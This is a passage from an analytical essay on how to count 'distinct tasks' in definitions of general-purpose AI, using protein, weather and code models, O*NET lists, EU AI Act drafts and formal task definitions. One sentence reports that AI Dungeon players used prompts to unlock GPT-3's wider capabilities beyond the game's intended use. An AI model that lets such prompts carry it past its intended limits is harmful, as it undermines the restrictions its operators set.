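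Google's current weather model is WeatherNext 3, described in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). Google's documentation lists 22 surface variables, 2 more that the model learned from weather stations, and 6 upper-air variables at 13 altitudes, for a total of 102. That is less than half of GraphCast's 227 because the list has 13 altitudes instead of 37. But WeatherNext 3 forecasts things that GraphCast does not, such as cloud cover and sunshine.

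The 22 surface variables also overlap. The list includes wind speed at ten metres and the eastward and northward winds from which Google calculates it. Precipitation appears four times, as three hourly estimates based on different data and one six-hour total. Google arranges all 22 variables under six headings: temperature and humidity, wind, solar irradiance, precipitation, clouds, and pressure and ocean. The same surface forecast therefore counts as 6 tasks by heading or 22 by variable. Of the surface and station variables, 21 are hourly, and the longest forecasts run for 15 days, or 360 hours, so counting each hour separately gives 21 × 360 = 7,560 tasks. Counting each location separately would multiply the total again, with no obvious limit, since *WeatherNext 3* claims in its abstract that the model can forecast temperature and humidity at any location, not only at grid points.

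Microsoft's Aurora goes beyond weather. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, first trained it on over a million hours of data, mostly about the atmosphere. They then fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on smaller sets of data, for four kinds of forecast:

- For air pollution up to five days ahead, Aurora matched or beat the existing physics-based system on 74% of targets.
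- For ocean waves up to ten days ahead, it did so on 86%.
- For the tracks of tropical cyclones up to five days ahead, it beat the official forecasts on all targets.
- For detailed weather forecasts up to ten days ahead, it beat the leading physics-based model on 92%.

*MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts for the South Asian monsoon, calls air quality, waves and hurricanes separate "tasks". This fits the way Aurora's developers worked, since a small team spent four to eight weeks on each round of fine-tuning. But each round also produced a new version of the model, so Aurora can be counted as one model that does four tasks or as four models that each do one.

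*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained on the atmosphere, the surface ocean, waves and sea ice together. The model treats all the variables as parts of one state. For nearly every marine variable evaluated, it gained about one day of forecast skill over physics-based models. Microsoft forecasts waves with a separate fine-tuned version of its model, while ECMWF includes them in its main model, so counting fine-tuned versions would give two answers for the same forecasts.

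ECMWF has a separate extension for air chemistry. *AIFS-COMPO* (2026) describes it as the first AI model to forecast a wide range of gases and particles worldwide every three hours. ECMWF (2026) has published experimental charts from it for up to ten days ahead. Another model, described in ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), makes experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

Even specialists' counts of variables depend on what they treat as one variable. Hahner and colleagues count five sea-ice variables in their model, but the fifth is the ice's velocity, which has an eastward and a northward part, so someone else could count six. *Aurora 1.5*, Microsoft's announcement of a new version of Aurora, says that the new version adds 22 variables to the original 4. Those 4 are only the surface variables, and *MAUSAM* also lists 5 upper-air variables at 13 altitudes. Microsoft's model card confirms that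 each of the 22 additions is for a single level. The total therefore rises more than sixfold, from 4 to 26, if the upper-air variables are left out, but only by about a third, from 69 to 91, if each is counted once per altitude.

### Programming

Most systems that write programs today are general language models, so "code model" here means programming ability alone, as benchmarks test it. The obvious ways to divide programming are by programming language and by kind of work.

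*Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026), a survey, gives counts of both programming languages and kinds of work. Among the collections it covers, CodeNet has 55 programming languages, CodeTransOcean has 45 and xCodeEval has 11. CodeXGLUE has ten kinds of work, including writing code from a description, repairing it and translating it from one language to another. Multiplying CodeXGLUE's ten kinds of work by CodeNet's 55 languages gives 550 tasks. HumanEval-XL instead combines instructions in 23 human languages with programs in 12 programming languages, which makes 276 pairs.

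Translation increases the count fastest because each direction between two languages counts separately, so *n* languages give $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation* (2025) tests 50 problems in all 240 ordered pairs of 16 languages, for a total of 12,000 instances. If writing and repairing code in each language also count, there are 16 + 16 + 240 = 272 tasks. A seventeenth language would add 34 more, one for writing, one for repairing and 32 for translating.

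Researchers in this field also use "task" to mean a single instance. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Technique* (2026) describes its three benchmarks as containing 1,062 "distinct translation tasks". A regulator who used "distinct tasks" in that sense would count more than a thousand within what the survey treats as one kind of work.

### Weak spots and task boundaries

Each of these models performs better in some parts of its field than in others. A sharp drop in one system's performance is not enough to define a task boundary, but it may reflect a difference between tasks that applies to every system.

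AlphaFold rates its own predictions with a confidence score called pLDDT, which runs from 0 to 100 according to *InterPro*. The average score is 71.64 in Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues' groups of two or more structures, and 58.95 for structures that match nothing else. AlphaFold 2 uses comparisons between related sequences, and an unusual protein may have fewer of these to compare. These proteins look like harder instances of one task, since the input, the output and the way to check the answer are the same as for any other protein.

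High confidence does not guarantee a correct structure. Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues examined groups without known annotations whose average confidence score was above 90, and found 1,770 pockets where another molecule might bind. However, 579 of the pockets took up more than 40% of the protein, which suggests that the predicted structure was not compact. They suspect that several of these predictions are wrong.

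The grain determines how much such failures matter. Groups that resemble nothing previously known make up 30.9% of the 2.3 million groups but contain about 4% of the proteins in the database. If AlphaFold got every protein in these groups wrong and every other protein right, it would score about 69% by group and 96% by protein.

Disordered proteins are a stronger candidate for a separate task. They have no single stable shape, whereas AlphaFold 2 returns one shape for each sequence. A system that handled them well would have to describe a range of shapes, and testers would have to judge it by a different standard. Since a task includes its standard of success, this is a good reason to count disordered proteins separately, regardless of how any system scores on them.

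The weather results differ most sharply at high altitude. GraphCast did better than HRES, ECMWF's physics-based model, on 90.3% of the 1,380 targets, and its lead was statistically significant on 89.9% of the 1,380. Excluding the highest altitude scored, roughly 20 kilometres up, raises the significant share to 96.9% of 1,280 targets. Both percentages come to about 1,240 targets, so GraphCast had almost no significant wins among the 100 targets at that altitude. A similar calculation gives about 64 significant wins out of 100 at the next altitude down.

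The steep drop probably doesn't mark a task boundary. Lam and colleagues note that training gave the lowest weight to errors in the regions where HRES did better. With different weights, the weak spot might have been elsewhere or absent.

*Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) finds that GraphCast also does worse in southern Brazil, but only in some seasons, and suggests fine-tuning it for winter conditions there. A forecaster in southern Brazil has the same job in winter as in summer, so this too looks like a harder set of instances of the same task.

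The results for extreme weather are less clear. GraphCast had no special training on tropical cyclones, yet it predicted their tracks significantly more accurately than HRES did at lead times from 18 hours to 4.75 days. But when Bodnar and colleagues compared AI models on Storm Ciarán, which hit north-west Europe in late 2023, only Aurora predicted the sudden rise in maximum wind speed. GraphCast and two other models missed it.

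GraphCast's training may partly explain its drop in performance. The training rewards a low average squared error, which Lam and colleagues found leads to blurrier forecasts at longer lead times. A blurred forecast can predict the expected wind well but the strongest wind poorly. Someone who issues storm warnings has reason to treat predicting the strongest wind as a separate task. The same reason applies to Aurora, which did well on Ciarán, so the boundary between the tasks depends on what is being predicted, not on GraphCast's drop in performance.

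In programming, some of the gaps are between widely used languages. *Leveraging Language Models for Log Statement Generation in Multilingual Scenarios* (2026) cites a study of seven languages in which the success rate for repairing security flaws was highest in Go, at 31.59%, and was 6.73% in C++. In *Multi-SWT-Bench*, Kusama, Nakashima and Tokumasu (2026) asked newer systems to write a test from a description of a bug. The test had to fail before the bug was fixed and pass afterward. The benchmark has 1,963 instances in eight languages. Every combination of model and method did better in Python than across all eight languages combined, and success rates in C++ were particularly low.

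A shortage of training examples can hardly explain the results for C++, which is one of the most common languages. Some of the gap may arise because the bugs in C++ projects are harder than those in Python projects. *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation* reduces this difference in difficulty by using versions of the same exercises in each language, and still reports disparities.

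A correct Python program is generally not a valid C++ program. This is a better reason to count programming languages separately than the gap in scores, because it would remain true even if a model scored equally well in both. But it also applies to all 55 languages in CodeNet, including any that a model handles perfectly, which is a drawback for anyone who wants few tasks.

### A threshold of ten tasks

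Suppose a system is general if it can competently do at least ten tasks. The table shows whether a system that is competent at every task in a given row counts as general at each grain.

| What counts as one task | Number of tasks | Source of the number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three fields, undivided | 1 | By definition | Narrow |
| **Proteins** | | | |
| A protein alone or with one kind of partner (AlphaFold 3) | 5 | Calculated from the kinds of molecule | Narrow |
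| A protein with any mixture of partners (AlphaFold 3) | 16 | Calculated from the kinds of molecule | General |
| A group of two or more similar structures | 2,302,908 | Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues | General |
| A group of similar sequences | 52,327,413 | Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues | General |
| A single protein | 214,684,311 | Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues | General |
| A domain | Over 361 million | Bertoni and colleagues | General |
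| **Weather** | | | |
| One of Aurora's kinds of forecast | 4 | Bodnar and colleagues | Narrow |
| A heading in WeatherNext 3's list of surface variables | 6 | Google | Narrow |
| A surface variable on that list | 22 | Google | General |
| A variable at one altitude (GraphCast) | 227 | Lam and colleagues | General |
| A scored target (GraphCast) | 1,380 | Lam and colleagues | General |
| One value in a ten-day forecast (GraphCast) | About 9.4 billion | Calculated from Lam and colleagues | General |
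| **Programming** | | | |
| Writing, repairing or translating | 3 | Counted from the kinds of work in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* | Narrow |
| A kind of work in CodeXGLUE | 10 | *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* | General |
| A language in CodeNet | 55 | *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* | General |
| An ordered pair of languages for translation | 240 | Calculated from *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation* | General |
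| One translation instance | 12,000 | *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation* | General |

The protein, weather and code models can each be classed as narrow or general, depending on how finely their tasks are counted. The weather model is narrow if each of Google's headings counts as one task, but general if each variable under those headings does. AlphaFold 3 becomes general when different mixtures of molecules count as separate tasks, and the code model becomes general when programming is divided into ten kinds of work instead of three.

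The fine-grained verdicts for proteins and weather barely depend on the strong assumption that the models are competent at every task. AlphaFold needs only ten correct groups out of 2.3 million to pass. GraphCast beat HRES, the leading physics-based model, on about 1,246 of the 1,380 targets, so it has more than a hundred times the required number even if competence means outperforming HRES.

For the code model, the competence threshold matters much more. A model that fails one of CodeXGLUE's ten kinds of work is competent at only nine and counts as narrow. If competence means repairing at least half the flaws in a language, the models in the seven-language study are competent in none of the seven, because the best rate was 31.59%. But if each flaw is a separate task, the same success rate in Go yields ten successes from a test set of only 32 flaws.

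A higher threshold changes the point at which a verdict flips, but the verdict can still depend on how tasks are counted. At a threshold of 1,000 tasks, a model that can program in all 55 languages is narrow if each language counts as a task but general if each translation instance does. GraphCast is narrow if each of its 227 variables counts as a task but general if the tasks are the 1,380 targets that Lam and colleagues made from 69 of those variables.

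## Counting tasks as people list and name them

These verdicts flip because whoever counts the tasks can choose how finely to divide them. One remedy is to use other people's divisions. On this criterion, two tasks are distinct if an accepted list has a separate entry for each, or if the people who ask for the work treat them as separate requests. In the restaurant kitchen, this means counting the dishes on the menu or the different things guests order.

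People can use this criterion without believing that the list reflects a natural division of work. Customs officers charge duty according to a published schedule of goods, and importers can look up the right heading even if they find it odd. A published list of tasks would make breadth scores checkable in the same way, since two people with the same list and test results would get the same score.

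### Ten tasks from an official list

The idea had practical appeal while the EU was drafting its AI Act. A 2022 draft applied to systems for "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition and translation. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* cites a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the draft definition, and another 13% were unsure.

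The paper compares four ways to sort systems: by how many distinct tasks they could in principle do (quantity), how well they do them (performance), how easily they take on new ones (adaptability), and whether new abilities appear as developers make them larger (emergence). For quantity, it draws on two definitions offered in 2022 by Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation. Under his temporary definition, a system is general-purpose if one can reasonably foresee it doing, without substantial modification, a broad range of tasks from an official EU list, for example at least ten. Under the definition he would prefer, a system must reach a minimum score on a standard EU test of generality, but he leaves the percentage blank.

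Moës's temporary definition has no competence threshold. A simple autocomplete program could in theory write the rest of a complex report, though badly, so the paper recommends that regulators consider performance as well. The EU ultimately settled on the phrase "a wide range of distinct tasks" in *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, without listing the tasks or specifying a number.

Since no official EU list existed, the paper suggests some alternatives:

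- O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, had about 19,500 task statements, each describing something that people do in a particular job.
- O\*NET also had about 300 "intermediate work activities", which are broader.
- BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, had 213 tasks, such as identifying the legal moves in a chess position and evaluating a random logical expression.
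- The *AI Index Report 2023* had broad categories such as computer vision, language and speech.

Ten tasks would be a very different requirement on each of these lists. It is about 0.05% of the O\*NET task statements and about 5% of the tasks in BIG-bench. The paper names only seven broad categories from the AI Index, so a system could reach ten there only if subcategories were counted.

### One task at four levels

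The O\*NET figures have changed since then. O\*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 entries in release 31.0. Above them are three levels of work activities, which O\*NET calls detailed (DWAs), intermediate (IWAs) and general (GWAs). In release 30.3, *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* lists 2,087 detailed activities and *GWAs to IWAs* lists 332 intermediate ones. There are 41 general activities.

Some changes to O\*NET's task list come from changes in its rules rather than in work. O\*NET used to keep a task on an occupation's list if its relevance rating was at least 10%. Release 29.0 raised the minimum to 25%, according to O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. This affected 80 occupations whose ratings were due for an update, and 466 task statements in another 228 occupations. If a statement fell below the new minimum, an AI system that could do the task lost one task from its count,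 even though the system had not changed.

A web developer's task shows how the levels fit together. The entries above that task are listed on the page *Write computer programming code* in Singulariki, an independent encyclopedia of work built from O\*NET data.

| Level | Number of entries | Entry for this task | Ten entries as a share of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task statement | 18,838 | Write supporting code for Web applications or Web sites | 0.05% |
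| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | Write computer programming code | 0.5% |
| Intermediate work activity | 332 | Program computer systems or production equipment | 3% |
| General work activity | 41 | Working with Computers | 24% |

In O\*NET, the activity "Write computer programming code" covers 21 task statements, from occupations as different as biologist and machine tool operator. If each statement counts as a task, a code model that is competent at all 21 easily passes Moës's threshold of ten. But the 21 statements count as only one task when activities are counted instead, and the model then needs nine more. A regulator who adopts O\*NET as the official list therefore still has to choose which level to count.

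### Overlap and abstraction

*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* sets two requirements that could guide this choice. Tasks on the list should overlap as little as possible, and they should be abstract enough to be meaningful but not so abstract that people have trouble understanding or applying them. The paper gives the example of O\*NET, which has separate task statements for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them, although both could be put in a single larger category.

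The 21 programming statements contain even plainer duplicates. The one about supporting code for websites appears word for word under both web developers and web and digital interface designers. Database architects and database administrators share a statement about coding database descriptions, except that a comma is in a different place. O\*NET links each statement to exactly one occupation, so a task that belongs to two occupations needs two entries. Counting each pair once leaves 19 tasks.

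Partial overlap between tasks is harder to remove. Biologists "program and use computers to store, process, and analyze data", while biostatisticians write code to analyse data with statistical software. The ugly duckling theorem shows that logic alone cannot determine whether these are one task or two.

Moving up the hierarchy removes much of the overlap, but it also groups quite different work together. In the sample rows of O\*NET's *Tasks to DWAs*, two actuarial tasks, working out an insurer's premium rates and cash reserves and helping to administer pension plans, both fall under "Manage financial activities of the organization". An insurer choosing an AI system would want to know which of the two tasks the system could do.

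One task statement can also belong to several detailed activities. In release 31.0, O\*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* has 24,087 links between statements and detailed activities, 5,249 more than the number of statements. A system can therefore get credit for two or more activities by doing one task. The same problem does not arise between detailed and intermediate activities, because each detailed activity belongs to exactly one intermediate activity.

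Effort might be a better guide to how abstract each entry should be. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* cites Yochai Benkler, who measures the size of a project's components by the time and energy contributors need to produce them. A list maker could similarly choose entries that each take a person about the same time. But working out one protein's structure in a laboratory can take months, while writing a short letter takes minutes. If each entry stood for a month's work, many proteins would get their own entries, and AlphaFold would count as extremely broad.

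### What outsiders can ask for

*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* identifies a system's tasks by what outside users can ask it to do, rather than by consulting a list. To make these tasks countable, the paper takes the system's application program interface (API), the set of commands through which other software can use it, and counts each command as one task. The paper acknowledges that this is not fully rigorous, because some commands are more general than others. For example, a command that accepts both images and text is more general than one that accepts only text.

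A language model with a single input box is a difficult case. Its one command takes text and returns text, just as AlphaFold can have one command that takes a protein sequence and returns a structure. If we count commands, both systems do one task. The paper seems to accept this, since one of its examples of a system that can be both very specialised and extremely complex is a language model that people can use only through a command for predicting the next piece of text.

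Yet people can use that one box to ask for a translation, a summary or a computer program. The model is general by the paper's own wording, which refers to the number of tasks users can ask for. The two ways of counting therefore give different results for the kind of system most people would name first as an example of general AI.

The computer game AI Dungeon gives a reason to count requests instead of commands. It used GPT-3, an early large language model, for fantasy role-playing. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* reports that players found certain prompts that gave them access to all of GPT-3's other capabilities. Players could therefore request many services through the input box of a game that offered only one.

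Counting requests requires a way to tell different requests from the same request repeated. A rough test is whether users have anything left to specify after providing their material. Someone who gives a language model a letter still has to say whether to translate it, summarise it or draft a reply. A biologist who gives AlphaFold a protein sequence has nothing to add, so submitting a second protein repeats the same request.

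This test separates AlphaFold from a language model, but it does not produce a task count. People could reasonably call "translate this letter into French" and "translate this letter into German" one kind of request or two.

A definition could also weight each request by what people pay for it. According to *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities*, a leaked document from OpenAI and Microsoft defined a system as AGI if it generates hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. The paper likens this to counting uses and weighting each by its financial value. It objects that this would make BlackRock's Aladdin, which managed $21.6 trillion in 2020, and probably Google's advertising algorithms much more general than language models. The objection is strong because a system can earn a lot of money from one task that many people want.

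### Work that nobody has as a job

O\*NET lists the tasks people do in their jobs, so it leaves out any task that belongs to no occupation, however useful. Predicting the structures of 200 million proteins has no entry, for example, because no occupation included it. New tasks are added to the list, but only as parts of human jobs. In release 29.3, a new source that uses AI and subject experts identified drone-related tasks in 55 occupations, according to O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*.

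Whether this is a defect depends on what the definition is for. If AGI means AI that can do people's work, a list of people's work is the right place to start. The list is less suitable for judging a system whose abilities have no human counterpart, because those abilities would not count.

*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* predicts that specialists would have to keep updating any official list. It suggests that a general framework for telling tasks apart could instead cover tasks not known in advance. Such a framework would be useful, but it would itself be a distinctness criterion, and the main attraction of a list was that it didn't need one.

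A list can also make a system look more capable than it is. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* cites social science research that has repeatedly found that workers do more than their prescribed tasks. People can also do many things without being able to state the rules they follow. A system could therefore do everything on O\*NET's list for an occupation and still be unable to do the job.

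### Merging and splitting tasks to change the score

Developers may have reasons to want a particular count. A company with a code model will prefer to count programming as one task if being general-purpose brings extra legal duties, but as 21 tasks if it wants to advertise the model as AGI. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* warns that developers could also deliberately fall short of a threshold, in the number of tasks or in how well the system performs them.

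An official list helps because developers cannot edit it themselves, although they can lobby the people who write it. Moës's wording covers tasks that one can reasonably foresee a system doing without substantial modification, so a company could not escape the definition by advertising only nine of the tasks its model can do.

Counting API commands offers much less protection, because the developer writes the commands. A company could put translation, summarising and programming behind one command to make its model look narrow. It could also give AlphaFold separate commands for enzymes, antibodies and a dozen other classes of protein to make it look general. Neither change would affect what users can get from either system.

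### No list includes everything

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no collection of tests can represent general ability. They compare such collections to the museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book, which is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include one for carrots and one for things that can tickle you. The last door is labelled "Everything Else" and leads outside.

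Raji and colleagues base part of their case on how people choose the tasks. GLUE's developers asked colleagues for ideas for their set of language-understanding tests and received about 30. They narrowed these down mainly for practical reasons, such as licences, awkward formats and whether existing systems already did too well. The remaining eight or nine tasks do not systematically cover the skills needed to understand language, and Raji and colleagues note that they omit proper handling of negation. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, has categories that range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach".

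BIG-bench has many more tasks than GLUE, and Morris and colleagues want a living benchmark that keeps growing. Raji and colleagues reject this kind of solution because adding tasks to a benchmark will never make it cover everything.

A regulator can reply that an incomplete list is adequate if it sorts systems well enough for the law in question, as a customs schedule only has to sort goods well enough to tax them. This reply is fair and compatible with much of what Raji and colleagues say, since they support tests of concrete, well-defined tasks. Their objection applies when somebody infers that a system has general ability because it does 200 of the 213 tasks in BIG-bench. An accepted list is therefore a better basis for a legal category than for a definition of AGI.

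### The four systems on the list

The table applies Moës's threshold of ten to the four systems. It assumes that each is competent at the work it was built for.

| System | O\*NET task statements | O\*NET detailed activities | API commands, if there is one input box | Kinds of request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | 1 or 2: narrow | A few at most: narrow | 1: narrow | 1: narrow |
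| Weather model | About 3: narrow | A few: narrow | 1: narrow | A few: narrow |
| Code model | Up to 21 for writing code: general | 1 for writing code, perhaps a few more for other work: probably narrow | 1: narrow | 3 to 10, depending on who names them: either |
| General language model | Many: general | Many: general | 1: narrow | Many: general |

O\*NET lists 25 tasks for biochemists and biophysicists. One of them, "Determine the three-dimensional structure of biological macromolecules", fits AlphaFold if predicting a structure counts as determining it. Another is to study the spatial configurations of molecules such as proteins using x-rays or electron microscopes. AlphaFold uses neither, but someone who cares only about the result could count this task too. The same one or two tasks cover all 214 million proteins, as well as AlphaFold 3's combinations of proteins with DNA and RNA.

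For the weather model, the relevant tasks under O\*NET's *Atmospheric and Space Scientists* occupation are developing or using computer models for weather forecasting, interpreting data to predict the weather, and formulating predictions. These tasks describe a person working with a model, so it is debatable whether the model does them by itself. Aurora's forecasts of waves and air pollution might add a few tasks from other occupations, but probably not enough to reach ten.

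The code model's result depends more than the general language model's on the assumption that the model is competent at its tasks. Singulariki reports that researchers rated all 21 programming tasks as work that language models could speed up, and that Anthropic's usage data show people using AI for ten of them. Neither finding shows that a model can do the tasks well enough on its own. The general language model can fail more tasks without changing its result, because it can also earn points outside programming, such as by writing grant proposals (a biochemist's task) or user manuals (which O\*NET's *Occupation keyword search* lists for programmers).

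O\*NET has 21 entries for programming and only one or two for protein structure, largely because it lists tasks by occupation and many more occupations involve programming. If brewers, farmers and pharmacists had to determine protein structures at work, O\*NET would need an entry for each occupation. With enough such occupations, AlphaFold would pass the threshold of ten without any change to the model.

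## Counting tasks by formal structure

AlphaFold's count on O\*NET could rise because brewers and pharmacists changed what they do at work. A criterion based only on the tasks themselves would avoid this. Mathematics and computer science have several ways to define when two problems have the same structure. Two tasks could count as the same if they have the same inputs, outputs and measure of success, if they differ only in some adjustable numbers, or if a procedure converts each into the other.

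### The same inputs, outputs and measure of success

A formal description of a task can have four parts:

$$t = (X, Y, m, D)$$

*X* is the set of possible inputs, *Y* is the set of possible outputs, *m* scores each output for a given input, and *D* is a probability distribution for how often each input comes up. For AlphaFold, *X* contains amino acid sequences, and *Y* contains three-dimensional structures. *m* measures how closely the predicted structure matches the real one, and *D* describes which proteins people submit.

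Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, has a similar definition of a task. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a set of tests for robot learning, defines each task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state after an action, the reward, the number of steps and how much less later rewards count. Tasks may differ in any of these.

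The distribution *D* makes tasks hard to count, whether or not we use it to tell them apart. One laboratory might submit 60% human proteins and 40% bacterial ones to AlphaFold, while another submits 59% and 41%. If a different *D* makes a different task, these laboratories have different tasks, and AlphaFold does an unlimited number of tasks. If *D* makes no difference, tasks start to merge, and all those that involve text can merge into one.

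A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. To get a translation, a user supplies an instruction and the letter to be translated, and the model continues that text with the translation. It produces summaries and computer programs the same way. *X* is the set of all texts, *Y* is the set of tokens, and *m* is the probability that the model gave to the token that follows. On this description, a general language model does one task, next-token prediction.

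An obvious objection is that translation and summarising have different standards. A good translation keeps every sentence, and a good summary leaves most of them out. But standards can merge too. Suppose there are *n* tasks with measures $m_1, \dots, m_n$. Put the number of the task into the input, so that each input is a pair $(i, x)$, and define

$$M\big((i,x),\,y\big) = m_i(x,y)$$

This is one task with one measure, which applies the same standard to each input as before. In a request to a language model, the instruction takes the place of the number *i*.

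Robotics researchers similarly combine many tasks into one when they train a system on all of them at once. In Yu and colleagues' set-up, the system receives a code for the current task along with the state of the world, and must maximize its average reward across all the tasks. *Extended Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to collections of tests for general intelligence, arguing that such a collection defines one specific task, which is to get the highest score on it.

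Merging works for any list of tasks, such as playing chess and making omelettes, so a count of one is not evidence of anything special about language models. Banning merged tasks would be difficult because they have the same four parts as any other task, so the definition provides no way to recognise them.

Tasks that most people would consider the same can also count as different because success is measured differently. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) reports that new reward functions replaced Meta-World's original ones at some point, and that researchers went on to compare results from the two versions. In both versions, one task required the robot to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, but the highest reward was about 1,200 in the old version and 10 in the new one.

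The change in rewards greatly affected the learning method PaCo, which succeeded 26.2% of the time on a set of ten tasks with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones. But someone who only wants objects moved would consider the two versions the same task. To count them as one, we have to say which differences in reward to ignore.

### The same up to a change of parameters

Yu and colleagues built Meta-World because they thought earlier tests of robot learning used tasks that were too similar. One popular test made a simulated robot run in different directions and counted each direction as a separate task. They accept that these are "technically distinct tasks", but a robot that has only practised running has little chance of quickly learning to open a door.

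Meta-World has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a window or closing a drawer. Variation within a task is *parametric*, meaning that only numbers change, such as the position of an object or a goal. Differences between tasks are *non-parametric*, meaning that they can't be described by continuously changing numbers. Reaching for a puck in a new place is therefore the same task, while opening a window is a different one. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction for a simulated running robot, treating running at different speeds as one family of tasks and running to a given place as another.

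This fits how people usually talk, since they wouldn't say a cook had learned a new skill because the stove moved half a metre. But even the tasks in Meta-World can be counted in several ways. *Graceful task adaptation with a bi-hemispheric RL agent* (2024) describes each of the 50 tasks as containing 50 sub-tasks with different positions, which makes 2,500. Yu and colleagues also define a task as a reward function together with an initial object position and a target position, and note that this gives an infinite variety.

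Some cases fall between parametric and non-parametric variation. *Graceful task adaptation with a bi-hemispheric RL agent* puts a wall in the robot's way and classes this as "minor non-parametric variation". But setting the wall's height to zero removes the wall, so changing a single number turns one task into the other.

The rewards provide another such number. McLean and colleagues explain that the original reward for picking and placing had separate parts for reaching the object, grasping it and moving it to the goal. For the reaching task, the designers kept only the first part. If each part has an adjustable weight, setting the weights for grasping and moving to zero turns picking and placing into reaching.

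In fact, a number can connect any two of the 50 tasks. They share a set of actions and describe the world with the same 39 measurements, so one can blend their rewards:

$$R_\lambda = (1-\lambda)R_1 + \lambda R_2$$

One can blend the next-state probabilities in the same way. The robot has to open a window at $\lambda = 0$ and a door at $\lambda = 1$. Halfway between, the world follows the window's rules half the time and the door's rules the other half, which is odd but still a valid Markov decision process. "Non-parametric" can therefore only mean that no *reasonable* parameter connects two tasks, and somebody has to decide which parameters are reasonable.

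Yu and colleagues also note that closing a drawer and pushing a block can look like nearly the same task for some positions of the drawer and the block. Two instances of different tasks may then be more alike than two instances of the same task.

Ben-David and Schuller (2003), in *Exploiting Task Relatedness for Mulitple Task Learning*, make the choice of parameters explicit. They wanted to explain why a system that learns several related tasks together can need fewer examples of each. Earlier work had treated tasks as related if a particular learning algorithm got similar results on them. Ben-David and Schuller instead count two tasks as related if some transformation in a known family, *F*, turns the distribution that one task's examples come from into the other's. *Task-group Relatedness and Generalization Bounds for Regularized Multi-task Learning* (2014) calls such tasks "*F*-related".

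Suppose four clinics photograph moles so that a program can pick out the dangerous ones. The patients are alike, but clinic B's camera is tilted, clinic C's pictures are too dark and clinic D's are mirror images. The number of tasks depends on *F*:

- If *F* contains only the transformation that changes nothing, there are four tasks.
- If *F* also contains rotations, A and B merge, which leaves three.
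- Adding changes of brightness leaves two.
- Adding mirror images leaves one.

This approach puts each task in exactly one group, which can then be counted as one task, provided that *F* contains the inverse of each of its transformations and the combination of any two. Grouping tasks by a cut-off for similarity doesn't guarantee this, because it may put Spanish with both Portuguese and Italian but keep those two apart.

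The person applying the theory has to supply *F*, usually from knowledge of where the data came from. Ben-David and Schuller prove guarantees about how many examples a system needs, and according to *Learning Multiple Tasks with Kernel Methods* these hold for each task, not just on average. The guarantees do not apply if *F* fails to connect the tasks. If *F* is so large that it connects everything, knowing that two tasks are related does not help a system learn either of them.

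However, this tests whether *F* is useful for learning, which is not quite the same as whether it gives the right count. Ben-David and Schuller define when tasks are related, but related tasks can still be separate tasks, so treating them as one goes beyond that definition.

There are good physical reasons to group some tasks into families. Rotating a protein does not change its structure, so nobody would count each orientation as a separate task. But this does not settle whether insulin and haemoglobin count as separate tasks, since no rotation turns one into the other.

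### The same if each reduces to the other

Computer scientists often compare problems by *reduction*, a procedure that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second solves the first. An instance is one specific case of a problem, such as colouring the corners of a triangle red, green or blue so that no two neighbouring corners match.

Satisfiability solvers are programs that take a logic formula and search for a way to make each variable true or false so that the whole formula is true. They accept no other kind of input, so the reduction has to express the triangles and colours of the colouring problem as a formula.

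Call the corners A, B and C. For each corner and colour, there is a variable that is true if the corner has that colour. For example, $x_{A,r}$ means "A is red". Three corners and three colours give 9 variables. The formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, that must all hold:

| Condition | Example | Number of clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Each corner has some colour | $x_{A,r} \lor x_{A,g} \lor x_{A,b}$ | 3 (one per corner) |
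| No corner has two colours | $\lnot x_{A,r} \lor \lnot x_{A,g}$ | 9 (three pairs of colours for each of three corners) |
| Neighbours differ | $\lnot x_{A,r} \lor \lnot x_{B,r}$ | 9 (three colours for each of three sides) |

The symbol $\lor$ is "or" and $\lnot$ is "not", so the last example means that A is not red or B is not red. The formula has 21 clauses. A solver might make $x_{A,r}$, $x_{B,g}$ and $x_{C,b}$ true and the other six variables false, which means A is red, B is green and C is blue. With only two colours, the formula would have 6 variables and 12 clauses, and the solver would report that no solution exists.

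The same recipe works for any number of corners *n*, connecting lines *e* and colours *k*. It gives $nk$ variables and

$$n + n\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + ek$$

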